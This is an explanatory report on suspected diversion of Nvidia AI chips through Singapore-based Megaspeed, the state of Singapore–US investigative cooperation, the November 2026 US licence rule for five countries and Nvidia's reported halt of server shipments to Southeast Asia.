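Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and was a partner of Nvidia. American authorities suspect it of diverting AI chips to China. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. In June, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed and checked how the company was using the chips.

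Tham reports that the police found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed executive had committed offences relating to the company. They did find that the executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information, for which the executive received a stern warning and a ban on returning to Singapore. Neither outcome settles whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in November 2026 that the investigation of the company was continuing.

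The inspection supports Singapore's claim that it lets American officials check on companies there. But Singapore has complained that it gives more help than it receives. In *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, Ng (2026) reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests. The ministry was especially unhappy about a case involving Supermicro.

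In an earlier example, from April 2026, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, answered a member of parliament's question about a US indictment of 19 March over the diversion of AI technology to China. He said the US had not approached Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026).

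This weakens the American case against Singapore a little. If Washington believes chips are being diverted through a country, sharing evidence with the local police is an obvious step. American investigators may have had reasons to hold back, such as protecting sources or an ongoing prosecution. In November the two governments agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, Teo said in AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

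### The November 2026 licence rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department reintroduced licensing for advanced AI chips, this time for exports to five countries: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It said all five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence whether they ship the chips from the US or from another country. The requirement also applies to transfers within a country, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). A data-centre company in Johor must therefore apply for a US licence to sell its servers to another company in Malaysia.

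Ng said the rule was aimed at both rerouted shipments and remote access. It requires a licence for each delivery to address rerouting, and a separate licence for data centres to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. The rule affects fewer countries than the diffusion framework but restricts Chinese tenants more directly, since the framework limited them mainly by limiting chips.

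AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the details. The same day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters in Manila that the country could manage the effect on chips that companies bill to Singapore and send elsewhere. Wong was more concerned about chips that local companies and data centres use, and offered to help American officials check on them. Companies that used Singapore to get around the controls would face "clear and firm" action.

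Teo said Singapore wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had continued to set up operations there. Teo also met Kessler, the head of US export controls, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singaporean users. According to Singapore's statement on the meeting, both sides acknowledged a strong record of cooperation between their agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the home affairs ministry's complaint about the FBI.

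Beijing threatened to retaliate. In 2025, Malaysia accepted much of Washington's argument about diversion, but the new rule treats it no better than countries that had done less. Other governments therefore have reason to doubt that voluntary tracking will spare them from controls. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warned of damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, but also saw an opportunity to strengthen local oversight.

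Ten days after the announcement, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers about the halt. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, and the three companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last or would end once Nvidia and its partners had worked out how to comply.

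The rule does not require such a halt, because companies may still ship with a licence. If the report is right, the immediate effect on lawful buyers was harsher than the rule requires, and Singapore's talks with Kessler had not prevented it. Kevin Chen, of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, thought the episode mattered more to relations with the US than tariffs did. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026), he argued that Washington had become more willing to act alone to protect its security interests in advanced chips, even at the expense of allies and partners.
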